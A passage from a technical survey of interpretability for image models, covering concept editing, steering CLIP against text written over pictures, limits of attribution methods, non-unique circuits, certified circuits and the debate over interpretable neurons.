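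Their Waterbirds example tests the cause of an error by both strengthening and removing concepts. The model labelled a waterbird "landbird" with 54% confidence, and its most active concepts included "tree" (2.53) and "rock" (2.46). Raising both to 5 increased the confidence in "landbird" to 94%. Setting both to zero changed the answer to "waterbird", with 89% confidence. This is better evidence than removal alone, because damage to the representation would be unlikely to shift the answer in the expected direction both times. However, the edit needs only the named dictionary, not the links between concepts.

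Over the whole dataset, Li and colleagues report that concept editing improved accuracy on the worst group by 48.2% and beat existing methods by 23.8%. These are probably percentage points. A benchmark listing for *Inside the Visual Mind* gives a final accuracy of 98.5%, so a gain of 48.2 points would mean a starting accuracy of 50.3%, close to the 48% that Chen and colleagues measured for their unchanged model.

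Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) also improved results on Waterbirds by suppressing SAE features, and found that middle layers worked best. Only 10–15% of neurons and features could be used to steer the model, so many dictionary entries may be accurate descriptions but useless for steering.

### Text that overrides the picture

CLIP can also follow misleading text. If someone writes "pizza" across a picture of a dog, the model may answer "pizza". Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD to find circuits for such attacks by comparing pictures with and without added text. For each part of the circuit, they calculated the average difference v between its normalised outputs on the two versions, then subtracted that direction from new outputs:

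h_new = h − α · max(0, c) · v

Here h is the output for one image patch, c measures how much of v is in h, and α sets the strength of the intervention. For h = (3, 1), v = (1, 0) and α = 1, c is 3 and the new output is (0, 1). The circuit determines where to intervene, and v works like a concept direction for the attack.

Steering cut the attacks' success rate from about 40% to about 3% or less. Żukowska and colleagues report these results at a steering strength that reduces success by at least 90%, so the effect on accuracy is more informative than the reduction. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by little more than one percentage point for large and small text, but by about seven points for text in a border around the picture. On the attacked pictures, steering recovered roughly half to two thirds of the lost accuracy, so stopping the model from following the text did not always make it recognise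 the object.

Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so Vi-CD had found useful places to intervene. It finds somewhat different class circuits from one set of pictures to the next, but an intervention can succeed without the circuit being unique.

### What a successful removal proves

Removing the layer 9 feature raised the AUC, so the feature influenced how the model ranked the pictures. But it may not detect graffiti specifically, because a feature that responded to any bright lettering could have produced the same result. To test the label, a researcher could measure the feature's response to a wagon with a company logo and to a wall with graffiti. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, warn that common checks of automatic labels, such as similarity scores from CLIP, do not measure whether a description is faithful to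 the concept.

Removing the graffiti feature also does not validate the rest of the circuit. The result would be the same if the "container" and "wheel" features had the wrong names or no real link to "freight car". Testing the graffiti link itself would require blocking only the graffiti feature's effect on the "freight car" feature and leaving its other effects intact.

A failed removal is also ambiguous, because a second graffiti feature could cause the errors on its own, as in the OR classifier from the first section. The errors that remain at an AUC of 0.904 could come from such a feature or from another cue.

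The removals also do not show whether circuits help people find cues they do not already suspect. Adebayo and colleagues' study could be adapted to test this. Auditors who have not heard of the graffiti problem would each receive maps, a dictionary ranked by attribution, or a circuit, all for the same model and pictures. Those with a dictionary or a circuit would choose one feature to remove, and those with maps would name a suspected cue for someone else to match to a feature. Comparing the resulting AUC and the accuracy on real freight cars would show which explanation led to the best repair, and whether the circuit improved on the ranked dictionary.

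## Attribution as a common basis, and its limits

Researchers use only a few methods to score pixels, concepts, neurons and connections. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, see these shared methods as a common basis for the field. They conclude that attribution methods for input features, training data and model components differ mainly in what they score. If they are right, heatmaps and circuits share the same mathematics, but their results may still disagree.

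### Three techniques

Zhang and colleagues sort attribution methods by technique.

| | Input features | Training data | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover a patch of the picture | Remove a training picture and retrain | Patch an activation |
| Gradient | Gradient times input | Compare the loss gradients of a training and a test picture | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

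The methods in the last row remove many different combinations of items and record the output each time. They then fit a linear model that predicts the output from which items were left in, and use its coefficients as scores. The items are image regions in LIME, training images in datamodels and network components in COAR.

The techniques also share weaknesses. If a training set contains two copies of a picture, removing one and retraining changes little, so both copies score close to zero even if the model needs one of them. The OR classifier from the first section has the same problem with whiskers and ears. Linear approximation doesn't solve this problem, because a linear model fitted to all four combinations of whiskers and ears gives each concept a weight of 0.5 in both the AND and the OR classifier.

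A common basis is useful in practice because improvements to one method can transfer to others. LibraGrad's gradient correction, for example, was first used to improve heatmaps and later made Kim, Kim and colleagues' feature circuits much more faithful. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for more such transfers in the gaps in their classification. In 2025 they listed no component method that used second derivatives, although such methods existed for inputs and training data. *When Attribution Patching Lies* has since used second derivatives to correct attribution patching.

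The mathematical unification is most complete for input features. Eight common methods, including integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME, approximate the model near one input with a simpler function. They differ only in how they define "near" and how they measure the error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that something similar may hold for training data and model components, but don't prove it.

They also acknowledge that SAE-based methods do not fit their three techniques. This is a large exception for image models, where SAEs now supply many of the concepts. Learning a dictionary determines which units attribution can score, so it has to come first. Fel and colleagues' split between extracting concepts and scoring them is therefore still needed.

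### One formula, conflicting scores

Even a single method can give very different scores to pixels and to hidden units. Suppose a pixel x feeds two hidden units, h₁ = x and h₂ = x, and the output is h₁ − h₂. At x = 1, gradient times input gives the pixel a score of 0, h₁ a score of 1 and h₂ a score of −1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores.

All three scores are correct. Changing the pixel doesn't affect the output, while removing h₂ raises it by 1. The hidden units' scores add up to the pixel's score, as they must for any method whose scores sum to the change in output. But matching totals are a weak form of agreement, since scores of 100 and −100 would also add up to 0.

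Zhang and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which feature attribution gives no sign that a model relies on a sensitive feature, but component attribution finds neurons that encode biased patterns. They leave it to future research to establish when different kinds of attribution support or contradict each other.

### What complete scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used methods cannot reliably answer a question people often ask of them, which is how the output would respond if one feature changed slightly. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

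- **Complete:** the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), then feature j gets the score it would get from f_j alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over the different sets of other features that could be present.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and must decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near x, such as "brightening this pixel raises the output" and "brightening it lowers the output". Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a correct decision when one or the other description is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any decision rule,

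specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee more than guessing does.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range in question, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

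A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. The input is a pixel with a brightness of 0.5, the baseline is black (0), and straight lines join the outputs below. By completeness, the score must equal the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0.

| Output at brightness | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling near 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
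| Flat everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat only near 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 0 can occur whether the output is rising, falling or flat. The model with the largest score would not respond at all to a small change in brightness. The general proof works similarly, by changing the function outside the range to give the feature any desired score.

This is a worst-case result, and the problem might be less severe in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. For models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they report that the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in between a quarter and half of the models. As printed, this result seems to need a further condition, such as a baseline that averages zero. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, which their stated condition allows, the signs differ in only about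 2% of models.

They also trained ten convolutional networks on each of three standard small-image datasets and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of changing a pixel by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. So did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, although these sometimes did much better on tabular data. This is a harsh test for heatmaps, because people look at regions and a single pixel rarely matters. But the theorem also extends to groups of features, so it still applies when people look at regions.

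Some questions escape the theorem:

- If the model is linear, the methods recover its behaviour exactly. Concept scores at the penultimate layer are safe for this reason.
- For small enough changes, the plain gradient is reliable.
- Anyone can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, if the output cannot change faster than the pixels do. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features.

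The theorem also leaves integrated gradients intact as a way of dividing credit for the difference between a picture and a baseline.

The argument applies beyond pixels to concepts scored with integrated gradients at earlier layers, provided the rest of the network is flexible enough. The links in Kim and colleagues' concept graph have such scores, so their removal tests were needed to find out whether the scores predicted anything. Removing one concept takes a single extra run, far fewer than searching over combinations of pixels would take.

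*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings meant to hold across several models. Suppose stripes and hooves almost always appear together, and one accurate model relies more on stripes while an equally accurate one relies more on hooves. A single ranking that places one feature above the other must be wrong for one of the models. A computer has checked the four-line core proof. The result doesn't rule out a correct ranking for one fixed network, but it means that a ranking can change after retraining without any error in the attribution method.

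### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Circuit researchers avoid some of these problems by intervening on the network, but their criteria can accept many explanations of the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

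They ran each of the network's possible circuits with everything else removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A single neuron can be read as more than one logic gate. If a neuron computes a + b for binary inputs a and b, its values for the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. It can be read as an OR gate if only 0 counts as "off", or as an AND gate if only 2 counts as "on". Both readings can fit into a complete explanation of a network that computes XOR, because XOR can be built from different combinations of gates.

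Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite order, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. An algorithm passed if intervening on its steps and on the matching neurons always had the same effect. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms' steps and groups of neurons, with at least one for each algorithm. Intervention alone therefore did not single out one explanation.

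Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. An image classifier with 1,000 classes might therefore have fewer explanations per class than its size suggests, but nobody can list them all to check.

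The closest thing to an image experiment used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues could search only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

These counts probably exaggerate how much the circuits disagree. Circuits did not have to be minimal to be counted, so some of the 85 may share the same core and differ only in unnecessary neurons. But for the networks of different sizes, the search left out the largest circuits, so those counts may miss valid ones. The different interpretations of a single neuron are harder to dismiss, because they describe different algorithms.

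Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies:

- A circuit may not need to be unique if it predicts behaviour and helps people control the model. This fits the repair of misleading cues, where removing a graffiti feature can work even if other circuits contain it.
- Researchers could set stricter criteria, for example by accounting for every internal state and giving a causal reason for each part they leave out. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, because it did not single out one explanation in the experiments.
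- They could also require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.
- A unique explanation may be impossible. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions.

The need for several kinds of test is a good reason to combine families of methods. Fewer circuits will qualify if, besides reproducing the output, they must use concepts people can recognise and correctly predict the effect of removing each one. Méloux and colleagues did not test this combination, so how many fewer is unknown.

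### Certifying parts of a circuit

Repeated searches for a class circuit in a vision transformer often return partly different circuits. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address one cause of this, the choice of pictures. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each picture of the class at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the pictures that remain.
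3. Repeat many times and count how often each part enters the circuit.
4. Keep the part if its share of the runs is above a threshold τ, reject it if its share is below 1 − τ, and otherwise abstain.

This is randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers first used to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. Here the result holds for up to r additions, deletions or replacements of pictures:

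r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Suppose p is 0.9, τ is 0.95 and someone changes five pictures. A run deletes all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and the change makes no difference in those runs, so it can affect at most 41% of runs. A part that was in over 95% of the circuits will still be in over 54% of them, which is a majority. With six changes it could fall below half, so r is 5.

Anani and colleagues state the result as an unchanged decision, but this arithmetic guarantees only a majority, so the part could move from "keep" to "abstain", though not to "reject". The guarantee also requires deleting most of the pictures in each run, leaving about 13 of the 128 used in Vi-CD's searches. At p = 0.5 and the same threshold, the guarantee would fail if even one picture changed.

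The tests covered two ResNets and a vision transformer, using ImageNet and four sets of unusual or altered pictures. On the altered sets, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 41% fewer neurons. In the circuit for "African crocodile", the method kept neurons for teeth and abstained on one for birds, and the circuit's accuracy rose to 94%.

The bird neuron was probably easy to exclude because few crocodile pictures contain birds. A cue that appears in most pictures of a class, such as graffiti on freight cars, could pass the test easily, because changing five pictures would hardly affect it. A certified part therefore doesn't depend on a few particular pictures, but it may not belong to the object.

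Certification also doesn't show that the circuit is unique. If two attention heads do the same job and the search always finds the same one, that head can be certified while the other is left out, though a different search might certify the other. Certification therefore only partly answers Méloux and colleagues, because it removes instability caused by the data but still leaves a choice between equally good circuits.

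Żukowska and colleagues point out that these image circuits consist of neurons and don't show how information travels between them. The method could also certify connections, as Anani and colleagues did in a language model. Applying it to Vi-CD would take a lot of computation, because every repetition would have to test about 2,000 connections one at a time.

### Back to neurons?

All these results take the units as given. Most recent work on vision transformers uses SAE features, on the assumption that neurons mix too many meanings. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes that assumption, along with two famous examples of such neurons from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote.

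The signal from the car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread over dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network wasn't storing "car" there. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article, reports that Cammarata now also thinks the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape common to both.

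*Zoom In* had ruled out a shared property, so it would be useful to test the V explanation by showing the network plain V shapes. If that explanation is right, PURE, which splits a neuron by its inputs, may have divided a single concept that has two appearances.

There is evidence from vision, but it comes from a convolutional network. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, using the same data and model size. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely interpretable. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than unrelated ones. The result is important if it holds up, but what counts as "easy to interpret" is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata calls the essay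 a working hypothesis.

Much of the other evidence comes from language models:

- In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text.
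- At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Achtibat and colleagues similarly chose example pictures by relevance instead of activation, which made a seemingly mixed VGG-16 channel easier to understand. Some neurons may therefore look more mixed than they are because researchers have studied what activates them rather than how the network uses them.

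If the neuron results carried over to vision transformers, researchers could use an MLP's own hidden units as its dictionary. This dictionary would have no reconstruction error and would not change with an SAE's random seed. Researchers would also not have to train a transcoder to find links between concepts. They would still have to describe each unit and use attribution to find which ones mattered for a given image.

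Dictionaries might remain necessary for the residual stream. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that transformers probably pack extra features into the residual stream but not into MLP neurons, partly because packing them everywhere would cause too much interference. Kim, Kim and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, so those SAEs would not be redundant even if MLP neurons had no superposition. They don't appear to have tested the neurons directly by comparing their SAE features with a vision transformer's hidden MLP units.

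Neuron circuits could also become too large to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need per token when their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about 20-fold. So a dictionary could still be useful as a summary even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

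Directions may also be less reliable units than they seem. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Concept dictionaries usually treat a larger coefficient as more of the same concept. ViSAE's test on Waterbirds, for example, strengthened "tree" on that assumption. Hewitt searched for a direction whose effect changes with strength, so the result shows that the assumption can fail but not how often it does.

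Other researchers doubt that the new results change much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton could be right even if most neurons have one job, because naming the parts clearly doesn't explain how they work together.

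### Comparing models instead of methods

Colin and colleagues argue that researchers have put almost all their effort into building and comparing methods, and too little into finding out how interpretable models are and whether newer models are more interpretable. They propose using the existing tools to compare what different models represent and compute. They also want independent evaluators to measure whether people can understand a model, rather than experts who may be confirming what they already expect.

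Cammarata's retrained networks would be a good place to start. People who had no part in the work could read descriptions of neurons from the original and the improved InceptionV1, then predict which new pictures activate them. Much better predictions for the improved version would support the claim that its neurons are easier to understand, without relying on experts' opinions.

The methods' problems remain when they are used to compare models. In Zhang's pruning study, the most fragile model had the best deletion score, and changes in circuit size were almost unrelated to changes in heatmaps or SAE features. A model could therefore rank as more interpretable by one measure and less by another.
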